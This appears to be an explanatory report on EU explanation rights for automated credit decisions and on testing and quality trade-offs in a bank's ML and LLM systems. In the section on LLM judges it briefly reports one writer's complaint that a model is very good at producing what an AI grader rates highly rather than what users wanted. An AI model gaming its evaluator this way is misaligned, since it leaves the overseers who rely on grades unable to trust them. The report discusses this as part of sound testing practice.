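EU law gives people several rights to an explanation. The oldest comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this entitled people to an explanation of an individual decision, because the phrase "right to an explanation" does not appear in the articles. The nearest wording is in recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text.

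The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

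An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The judges suggested that it could be enough to show how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar question, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

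Because of the words "actually applied", a post-hoc list of reasons that does not match the model's behaviour would arguably fail the court's test, however plausible it is and however clearly the bank wrote it. The court did not say how accurate an approximation has to be.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to protect its formula as a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. A supplier can therefore still keep a model from the public, but it cannot use secrecy to avoid all outside scrutiny.

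These GDPR rights may not apply to the bank's decisions because an officer makes the final call. However, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court might reason similarly about a flag that the bank's officers almost never overrule.

Two newer rights do not depend on the word "solely":

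| Source | When it applies | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and a review of the decision |
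| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, fits the bank's case best. It covers any assessment that "involves" automated processing, even if an officer makes the decision, and it lets the applicant give her own view and request a review. The lender must also tell refused applicants that it used automated processing and how to contest the decision. Member states had to apply the national laws implementing the directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), so courts have had almost no time to interpret it.

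Article 86 of the AI Act applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, here the bank. It requires "clear and meaningful explanations" but does not define them (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs, which published a manual on the article for businesses, notes that the article gives companies no detailed instructions.

Its starting date is also unclear for lenders. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists it as applying from 2 August 2026. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and delayed the high-risk rules, as the Commission had proposed. The rules for classifying systems like the bank's as high-risk and the duties on accuracy and data quality now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces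 the amended dates, shows no postponement for Article 86 itself. An applicant could argue that the right already exists because the Act lists credit scoring. The bank could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

The dispute may matter little in practice, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 is relevant only when a person has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. By the same reasoning, the consumer credit directive should already cover most of the bank's refused applicants.

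The GDPR right could still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 that could have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, deleted the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until those negotiations finish, the existing Article 22 and the court's reading of it still apply.

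The bank's safest course is to explain every refusal that follows a flag as if all three rights applied. Flags from its own model are fairly easy to explain, because the software can test altered applications and report which changes would have removed the flag. The credit bureau's score is harder to explain. Telling applicants that a low bureau score caused the flag gives them nothing to correct, so the bank needs a contract that obliges the bureau to supply reasons with each score.

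## Testing whether a quality requirement is met

The bank cannot test its loan model the way a tester checks a payroll program. For the payroll program, the tester enters a gross salary of €3,000, works out the correct payslip from the rules and compares it with the program's output. The result applies to every employee whose salary lies between the same two tax thresholds, because those salaries go through the same code. If the tester adds a case on each side of every threshold, where mistakes are most likely, a few dozen examples can check most of the calculation. With the loan model, nobody can work out the right answer for a new applicant, and a right answer for one applicant is weak evidence that the model will be right about the next.

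### Missing oracles and unpredictable neighbours

Testers call a source of correct answers a test oracle. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces the problem of missing oracles to Weyuker, who described "non-testable" systems in 1982. For example, a weather simulation may be the only practical way to get the number it calculates, which leaves testers with no correct answer to compare it with. The problem is common in ML because developers use ML for tasks where they cannot write down a rule.

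When a loan ends, the bank learns whether the borrower defaulted. But suppose four people submit identical forms and one of them defaults. Even a good model would give all four the same flag, so it would be wrong about at least one of them. The bank can use outcomes to measure error rates over many loans, but not to determine whether a particular flag was reasonable when the model made it.

The other difficulty is that the model has no explicit thresholds like those between tax brackets. Even if it correctly leaves a nurse with an income of €31,000 unflagged, it may flag her at €31,100, and no line of code shows where the treatment changes. The bank also cannot test every possible form.

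One old workaround is to build a second system to the same specification and investigate any case where their outputs differ. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* notes that this is expensive and that separate teams can make the same mistakes. Two loan models trained on the same past decisions are even more likely to share a mistake.

### Metamorphic testing

A tester who does not know the right output may still know how two outputs should relate. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. *GenFair* (2025) gives the example of a sorting program, which should return the same list even if the tester reverses the input.

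The bank could write relations like these:

| Change to an application | Expected effect on the score | Fault that a violation might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missed payment to the credit history | Must not fall | The model learned a chance pattern from a few unusual loans |
| Add €5,000 of debt | Must not fall | The same |
| Change "Mr" to "Ms" | None | The model uses sex directly |
| Change the customer number | None | The model uses the number as a clue to the branch or year |
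| Enter income as €36,000 a year instead of €3,000 a month | None | The interfacing code converts units wrongly |

The bank can apply each change to 10,000 old applications and count how often the score moves the wrong way. It does not need to know which applicants repaid, so it can run the test on the day it finishes training a model.

A violation still needs interpretation, because the relation itself may be wrong. Suppose the risk score falls for 300 applicants when the test adds debt, and nearly all of them had no debts before. Someone who has never borrowed has no repayment history, so a first small loan may be a good sign. The bank might then restrict the relation to people who already have debts.

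*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes 12 relations for testing hospital models. For example, predicted risk of death should rise if a patient is ten years older or if blood lactate goes above a set level, and it should stay the same if the record names a different type of intensive care unit. The last relation is debatable because hospitals send different patients to different units, so the type of unit may carry real information about how ill someone is. The relations are based on medical guidelines, but clinicians had not yet reviewed them and they had not been checked on patient data, so the paper offers no evidence yet of how many faults they catch.

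The same proposal treats demographic fairness as a relation in which changing a protected attribute should not change the model's output. This test misses proxies for the attribute, such as part-time work, as it does when applied to refusal letters. Metamorphic tests in general check consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that gave every applicant a score of 0.5 would satisfy every relation in the table.

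### How many cases a pass mark needs

To check an error rate, the bank has to sample. Habibullah's sample requirement of 99.99% accuracy for identifying lanes allows one error in 10,000 cases. Suppose a model only just misses that level. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without an error is about 0.9999ⁿ. The team wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that an inadequate model seldom passes:

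0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,960

A team that sees no errors in about 30,000 cases can therefore claim 99.99% accuracy with 95% confidence. Each error raises the number of cases it needs:

| Errors seen | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 47,400 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |

The test can also reject models that meet the requirement. A model that averages one error per 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, would fail the zero-error version 78% of the time.

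These numbers depend on several assumptions, the most important being that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. For example, thirty thousand images of dry motorways provide no evidence of how the system will perform in snow.

The cases also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the images cover only a few stretches of road. The labels have to be almost perfect too. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 3.3% of the labels in popular benchmarks are wrong. At that rate, a flawless model would appear to make about 990 errors in 30,000 cases.

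Before testing begins, the team must decide how many cases to run and how many errors to allow. If it plans for 30,000 cases, sees one error and then extends the test to 47,400, a model whose error rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Some requirements are too strict to test this way. One car maker's target was to hit an object no more than once in a billion hours of driving. Supporting that with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a collision, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving nonstop.

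The bank's own targets are much looser, but its trial of 1,000 loans was still too small. The model flagged 60 of 100 defaulters, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69% for the true rate. It also wrongly flagged 90 of 900 good payers, which gives an interval of about 8% to 12%. Given these results, the model could comfortably meet both targets or miss both.

The refusal letters are an easier case. The limit on unsupported reasons is 1%, and the bank has 300 test cases. That is just enough if every letter is right, because the calculated minimum is 299. If one letter is wrong, the bank needs 473 test cases.

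### Testing for a gap between groups

Fairness requirements need more data, because the bank has to estimate two rates and then subtract them. Suppose the false positive rate is near 10% in both groups, and the bank wants to know the gap to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. With n repaying applicants in each group:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n) = 0.02, so n ≈ 1,730

This is manageable for men and women. If each sex makes up half of all applicants and 90% repay, the bank needs about 3,850 applicants. But if an ethnic minority makes up 5% of applicants and 80% of that group repay, only 4% of all applicants are repaying members of the group, so the bank needs about 43,000 applicants to find 1,730 of them.

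That figure assumes that the bank compares equal numbers from both groups. If it instead uses everyone in the larger group, it knows that group's rate almost exactly and needs only about 900 repaying applicants from the minority, or roughly 23,000 applicants overall.

Even this only measures the gap to within two points, which is weaker than showing that the gap is under two points. The interval just fits inside the limit if the measured gap is zero, but if the gap is one point, the margin has to be half as wide and the bank needs four times as many people. Under equalised odds, the bank would also have to compare true positive rates. With rates near 60%, the equal-numbers calculation gives about 4,600 defaulters in each group, and for this minority that means 460,000 applicants.

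A bank with 1,000 applicants a month would need three and a half years to see 43,000 of them, and would then have to wait for the loans to end. It would also have to lend to everyone the model flagged. By the time the result arrived, both the applicants and the model would probably have changed. I think the two-point requirement is often untestable as written for small groups.

 

### Variation between training runs

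Training involves chance, so the same program and data can produce models of different quality. For *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained each of several image networks 16 times with identical settings. The accuracy of one small network ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Even after they excluded runs that had plainly failed, accuracy differed by up to 10.8 percentage points between runs of the same network.

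Most of this variation comes from random seeds, but fixing the seeds did not remove it all. Across sixteen runs of a larger network with the same seeds, software and type of graphics processor, accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, though some of that spread is probably chance because a single class has few test pictures. Runs differ because the processor does many additions in parallel, and the order in which they finish varies and slightly changes the rounding. Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 84% did not know or were not sure that such variation existed.

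These networks are old, but the problem persists. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments, each run with 100 random seeds. Models that forecast time series, such as electricity demand, had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image models. Image models with better average performance were not more consistent. Researchers typically report three to ten runs, which can easily miss occasional bad ones. If one run in 20 goes badly, there is a 77% chance that a set of five will include no bad runs.

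Some of the measured variation between training runs may not matter in use. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines whether runs differ in quality or just happen to suit a finite test set differently. As the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, significant differences between runs on the wider population appeared at the point where accuracy began to fall. Well-tuned training may therefore be more consistent than test scores suggest.

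The bank also has an advantage over researchers who compare training methods. It installs one trained model with fixed parameters, so it can test that model and discard it if it fails. But the test result applies only to that model. Retraining can produce a model that behaves differently even if nobody changed the code, so the bank has to repeat the test each time.

### Variation in language model services

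An LLM's answers can vary even though its parameters stay fixed. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each candidate. Developers who want repeatable answers usually set the software to pick the most probable token every time. In principle, the same question should then always get the same answer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, showed how rounding can change a model's output when the hardware changes. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware configuration, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model produced a different word, and all the text after it could differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly affects probabilities close to 0% or 100% but significantly affects those between 20% and 80%, which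 fits this example.

A customer of an LLM service cannot easily control the rounding. The service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions, so the bank's letter could depend on how busy the supplier's computers were. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this effect of batch size as a primary reason why most such services give varying answers.

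Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one model that reasons at length, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but only 1.04 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. AIME has just 30 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation but required more computing resources.

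Two other papers found smaller effects that still complicate testing. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on 902 school mathematics problems, each worded in several ways, then repeated the test with identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong, about equally in both directions, so overall accuracy barely changed. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gave a model the same instruction in many runs on similar problems, and its accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. Short classification answers varied much less than long ones.

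When those researchers scored the same instruction three more times on one type of processor, they got 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3%. With a pass mark of 63%, the system would have failed once and passed twice. If a team can rerun a failed test until it passes, the pass mark serves no purpose. The requirement should state how many runs to do and how to combine their scores. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend reporting an average over several runs with error bars.

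Making the service fully repeatable would help developers reproduce a fault, but it would not improve the answers, because the bank would get the same wrong letter every time.

### Scores depend on the test set-up

An LLM's score also depends on the software around the model, such as the instructions it receives and what it can remember between steps. The effect can be large, as results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules a model has to discover by playing, show. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted set-up in November 2026. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the benchmark's makers in which the model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

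ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which is about an earlier model, explains the two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, and between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted one.

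OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew long. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize now reports both results.

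The standard set-up gives every company's model the same interface, which is useful for comparing them, while the adapted set-up is closer to how a customer would use this model. The bank should therefore test its letter-writing system with the exact instructions, settings and model version it will use, and use published scores to draw up a shortlist. If the supplier changes the model version, the old test result no longer applies.

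### Test cases the model has already seen

A test score is also misleading if the model was trained on the test cases. The loan developers can largely prevent this by keeping the training and test sets separate, but they have to watch for customers with several loans. If one of a customer's loans is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model's prediction for the second may rely partly on details of that customer learned from the first.

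Developers train LLMs on so much text that it may include published test questions and their answers. For this reason, ARC Prize reports top scores only on task sets that it has not published, one of which is fully private (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The bank can do something similar by testing on refusals made after the model's training ended. It should also get the supplier to agree by contract not to train on the test cases, because the bank has to send them to the supplier's computers to run the test.

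Test data can become contaminated without a leak. If the bank's developers reword the instruction 50 times and keep the version that does best on the same 300 letters, they have used those letters as a validation set and need a separate test set.

### Using a model as the judge

Checking 300 letters by hand is tedious, and checking 30,000 is impractical, so many teams have another LLM grade the output. This grader has its own error rates.

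Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad letters and wrongly objects to 5% of good ones, which sounds respectable. If the true share of bad letters is exactly 1%, the bank gets this result from 1,000 letters:

| | Judge objects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad letters | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good letters | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |

The judge marks nearly 6% of letters as bad, so a system that meets the 1% limit appears to fail badly. The bank can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates, but it has to estimate them from letters that people have checked. With 400 good letters, it could estimate the 5% rate at which the judge marks good letters as bad only to within about two points either way. The corrected share of bad letters could then be anywhere from zero to over 3%, which is too wide a range to show whether the system meets the 1% limit.

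The judge is more useful for sorting letters. Staff could read the 59 letters it flags and find nine of the ten bad ones, then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many it missed. They need the applicant's file to check each letter. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) mentions an argument that the end user is the only possible oracle, but an applicant can judge only whether a letter is clear, not whether its reasons match the loan model's.

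A judge's errors may also fail to cancel out. If the writer and the judge are similar models, they may overlook the same mistakes, as separate teams of programmers can. Developers who tune a system to a judge's grades can raise those grades without improving the system's work. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression of one model, but it is a good reason to have people regrade a sample after every round of tuning.

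### Writing uncertainty into the requirement

The bank's accuracy requirement includes no required confidence level. If a measured rate of 60% is enough, a model whose true rate is slightly below 60% will pass almost half the time. A better version would require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie on the right side of each limit, for a stated number of loans drawn from a stated population.

With 5,000 loans, 500 of them in default, the model would then have to catch about 64% of defaulters in the test and flag no more than about 9.1% of good payers. The stricter rule costs money, because the bank needs either a better model than its targets imply or a larger test. But the bank learns this before anyone signs the requirement. For the small ethnic group, the bank could admit that it cannot test a two-point limit on the gap, set a wider limit that it can test, and plan to narrow it as data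 accumulate.

The main international guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems is ISO/IEC TS 25058, a technical specification (ISO/IEC, 2024) that follows the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059. It expressly sets no exact measurements or thresholds, because these vary with the system, so the bank has to choose its own. For functional correctness, it lists metamorphic testing, expert panels, comparison with existing systems, scenarios chosen by stakeholders, simulation, field trials and tests of identified risks. Its advice on other qualities includes measuring response time in the production environment and checking whether retraining slows down predictions when both use the same computers.

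This is a sound checklist, and a team that followed it would avoid several of the mistakes above. It requires representative test data but gives no way to decide how much is enough. A second edition, which ISO/IEC lists as under development, is due to add quality measures.

### Scenario tests, simulation and proof

Random samples often miss rare failures. If one refusal in 500 goes to a couple who applied jointly, a random set of 300 refusal letters has a 55% chance of containing no such case. The bank can instead write 50 joint applications and check that no letter reveals one partner's debts to the other. Targeted tests find faults with little effort, but the bank cannot use them to estimate the overall error rate, because it chose the cases for being difficult. It needs both kinds of test and should report their results separately.

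Simulation can also test situations that are too dangerous to stage or too rare to wait for, such as a child running in front of a car. Its results depend on how accurately the simulator represents reality. For example, a bank could simulate a recession by making more salaried applicants default, but the test would then measure how well the model performs under the bank's own guess about who loses their job.

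For a small model, developers can sometimes prove that a requirement is met instead of testing a sample of cases. A decision tree with eight questions on each path has at most 256 endpoints, and a program can check all of them to prove that adding debt never lowers anyone's score. Some training software can also ensure that a model follows such a rule. Neural networks are harder to check because they can have far more cases. In a common type, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is a simple formula within each on-off pattern. Fifty units allow about 10¹⁵ patterns. Verification programs can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the computation still grows quickly with the size of the network, and a full proof about an LLM's letters is far from feasible.

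Proof also covers only what the bank can state exactly, such as "more debt never lowers the score". No analysis of the model alone can prove that it will catch 60% of next year's defaulters, because that depends on people who have not yet applied.

### Staged release

Some faults appear only in use, so a cautious bank would release a new model in stages. It could first run the new model alongside the old one and compare their flags, while still basing decisions on the old one. Then it could use the new model for 5% of applications, and later for all of them.

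*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that controlled evaluations were common but evidence from sustained operation was more limited. One of its examples is a research assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Users complained that the assistant missed easy-to-find information, and the developers could not tell whether bad search queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools were to blame until they began recording each step. When they updated the system, they ran the old and new versions side by side and moved users over gradually to avoid interrupting tasks already under way. This approach also lets a team stop a bad release early.

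A small first stage cannot confirm that the model meets the accuracy requirement. Five per cent of the bank's 1,000 monthly applications is 50. About five of those would end in default, and the bank would not know which five for years. However, the stage can reveal an obvious fault within days, such as a missing data field that makes the model flag 40 of the 50 applicants, while limiting the fault's effects to those 50 people.

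## How a change made for one quality alters the others

Suppose a test shows that the bank's model wrongly flags 13% of the women who would repay and 10% of the men who would. The parameters that produce these flags also determine how many defaulters the model catches, how it handles a blank field and which reasons the officer sees. Retraining on more women's loans to narrow this gap can therefore change all of these.

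In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "changing anything changes everything". If developers add or remove one input, training may give every other input a different weight. Suppose the bank removes rent from the model's inputs because applicants often misstate it. The retrained model then relies more on fields that carry similar information, such as working hours. More women than men in the bank's data work part time, so a change meant to make the model more robust can widen the gap between its results for women and men.

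Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience at Google and did not measure how often this happens. Their slogan is also a little too strong. The bank can write a rule in ordinary code, such as "never flag a loan under €200", without changing any parameters, although the rule still changes the system's error rates.

### Pareto fronts

Some conflicts between qualities are unavoidable, while others exist only because developers started with a poor model. A Pareto front helps to tell them apart. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, define it as the set of models that nobody can improve in either fairness or accuracy without worsening the other. Suppose the bank has four candidate models, each with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of good payers overall:

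| Candidate | Defaulters caught | Gap between men's and women's false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 4.0 points |
| B | 63% | 1.8 points |
| C | 60% | 0.5 points |
| D | 61% | 3.0 points |

D is not on the front, because B catches more defaulters and has a smaller gap. A bank that used D could become both fairer and more accurate by switching to B. Moving from B to C would narrow the gap by another 1.3 points, but the bank would miss three more defaulters in every hundred.

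This is only the front for four candidates, and a fifth model trained on better data might outperform them all. To find the true front, the bank would need to know the whole distribution of applicants. With limited data it can only approximate the front, and Fallah and colleagues show that the resulting errors affect groups unequally. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) presents a method for estimating the front by training a single model, with statistical bounds on the estimate.

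A conflict between two qualities is mathematically unavoidable when even the best possible model would face it. For example, if men and women default on loans at different rates, a bank's model that flags equal shares of each as likely to default must make some errors. If the bank could resolve a conflict by collecting more data on loans to women, that conflict was avoidable.

### Robustness against accuracy

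An applicant who guesses how the model works may alter a form to avoid being flagged, for instance claiming three years in a job instead of one. Attackers can fool image models similarly, by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches at each step for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered example.

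Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested adversarial training on small photographs of ten kinds of object. An ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 3.5% of pictures altered to mislead it. In a network of the same design, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered pictures to 45.8% but lowered it on unaltered ones to 87.3%, a drop of about eight points.

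People recognise both versions of such pictures, so a model that handles both must be possible, and the trade-off probably comes from the data and training methods. The bank's conflict is harder to resolve. If time in a job predicts default and applicants can lie about it, leaving the field out of the model loses useful information. The bank could keep the field and check it with employers, but this would take staff time.

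Defences can also harm qualities other than accuracy. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier research in which protecting a model against manipulation made it easier for an attacker to find out whose records were in the training data, or to reconstruct some of those records.

### Privacy against accuracy for small groups

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one person in the training data. Let M be a training method, and let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one person. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models:

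Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is small, the bank would have been almost as likely to get the same model without that person's record. In practice, training programs usually meet a slightly looser version of this condition by capping each record's influence on the parameters and adding random noise.

A simple count shows why privacy noise affects small groups more. To release the number of defaults in a group with ε = 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. Among 45,000 loans to men, an error of 14 defaults shifts the default rate by 0.03 percentage points. Among 200 loans to an ethnic minority, the same error shifts the rate by 7 percentage points, which is large compared with a base rate of 10%.

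*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reports this pattern in trained networks. A gender classifier trained on photographs with differential privacy was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than in the same model trained without it. Part of this conflict is unavoidable, because the noise has to hide any one person, and one person makes up more of a small group. The bank can reduce the small group's loss of accuracy only by collecting more records from that group, accepting weaker privacy or finding a method that wastes less information.

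Privacy can also limit monitoring. Shome and colleagues list this as one of seven trade-offs that developers face when they turn a prototype into a working product.

### Compression against fairness

Developers compress a model to make it faster or to fit it on a phone. They may prune it, which means setting the least important parameters to zero, or store each parameter with fewer digits. Overall accuracy often barely changes, but accuracy for a small group can still drop.

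Suppose the bank's model is right about 93% of 9,500 ordinary applicants and 80% of 500 recent immigrants. Compressing the model lowers its accuracy for the immigrants to 70% but doesn't change it for the other applicants. Overall accuracy falls only from 92.35% to 91.85%, so a developer who checks only that number will probably approve the smaller model.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) reported this kind of damage in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. Compression hardly affected their image models' overall accuracy, but errors rose disproportionately on a small set of pictures, often ones with features that were rare in the training data. This is probably because networks need some seemingly unimportant parameters to handle rare cases. The loss does not necessarily occur at every level of compression, so the bank can measure each group's error rates at several model sizes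 and stop compressing before they rise.

### Interpretability against accuracy

Two inputs from the loan model show where this conflict comes from. A short employment contract added 0.10 to the score of an applicant with low debts but 0.40 for one with high debts. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each field cannot reproduce both increases, so it will be too harsh on the first applicant, too lenient on the second, or both.

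The developers can fix this by adding one line: "short contract and high debts: add 0.30". The model is then exact and still readable. If accuracy depended on 2,000 such combinations, nobody could follow the list. How much accuracy developers lose by keeping a model interpretable therefore depends on how many combinations matter. For tabular data the loss may be close to zero, as it was for Cynthia Rudin's models of arrests and home loans.

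A bank that assumes it must sacrifice accuracy for interpretability may never try a simple model. It should train one and compare it with the more complex model on the same validation cases before choosing between them.

### How much accuracy fairness costs

Researchers have studied the conflict between fairness and accuracy more than the others. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) says this trade-off is generally accepted as ubiquitous, and cites Menon and Williamson's result that it grows with the correlation between group membership and the outcome. On the bank's riskier loans, where 20% of women and 40% of men default, flagging equal shares of women and men should therefore reduce accuracy more than on its ordinary loans.

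The accuracy lost by making a model fairer varies widely, even within one dataset. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), a measure of demographic parity improved by nearly 50% on a German credit dataset, with a 2% loss of accuracy. The accuracy loss was about the same on American census data. On the COMPAS data, small fairness improvements could reduce accuracy by nearly a third, although some solutions improved demographic parity by up to 33% with almost no loss of accuracy.

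*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024) found that most group definitions of fairness reduced accuracy only slightly when applied one at a time. The loss was larger when the classifier could not use the protected attribute. For one pair of definitions, this restriction lowered accuracy by 3% on census data and 10% on law-school data. A bank legally barred from using sex in lending decisions could therefore lose more accuracy when it makes its classifier fair.

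The best evidence for a small cost comes from public agencies. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four tasks in which a programme can help only a limited number of cases:

| Task | Cases selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 people | White, Black and Hispanic people |
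| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students of normal age for their grade and over-age students |
| Safety inspections of rented housing, San Jose | Set by inspectors' capacity | Higher-income and lower-income areas |
| Help for school projects at risk of going unfunded, United States | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

The uncorrected models reached a larger share of people in need in one group than in another. In the Kansas programme, the share was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers set a separate score threshold for each group to make the shares equal, then tested them on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four tasks.

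Their suggested explanation is that these programmes select only the highest-scoring cases, and at that end of the scale people just above and just below the cutoff are about equally likely to need help. Suppose the Kansas programme moves 50 of its 500 places from one group to another. If 45% of those who lose a place and 43% of those who gain one would have returned to jail, the programme reaches one fewer person in need, and precision falls by 0.2 percentage points.

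Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss of accuracy where a programme selects more people, or where a model predicts much better for one group than for another. The bank may face both conditions. It flags 15% of applicants, whereas the programme in El Salvador selected about 3% of students, and the bank's model is much less accurate for self-employed people. The bank also cannot simply copy the remedy, since separate thresholds for men and women may be illegal. The results from the four tasks refute the claim that fairness always substantially reduces accuracy, but the bank cannot use them to determine how much accuracy it would lose.

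According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), making a model fairer necessarily reduces its accuracy when the most accurate model has unequal errors across groups and developers cannot improve its predictions for the worse-off group. They can then equalise the errors only by making predictions worse for everyone else. Often the second condition does not hold, and the paper cites projects in which more data, or a correction for bias in existing data, improved both fairness and accuracy. Biased records can also make the loss of accuracy look larger than it is. If a bank branch wrongly recorded women's late payments as defaults, some of a fairer model's correct predictions would be counted as errors.

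### Updates that break correct predictions

Even an update with no purpose except accuracy can damage other qualities. Suppose the bank retrains its model because the mix of applicants has changed, then runs both versions on the same 10,000 past loans. Accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, but 300 cases that the old model judged correctly are now wrong:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
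| Old model right | 8,900 | 300 | 9,200 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 300 | 800 |
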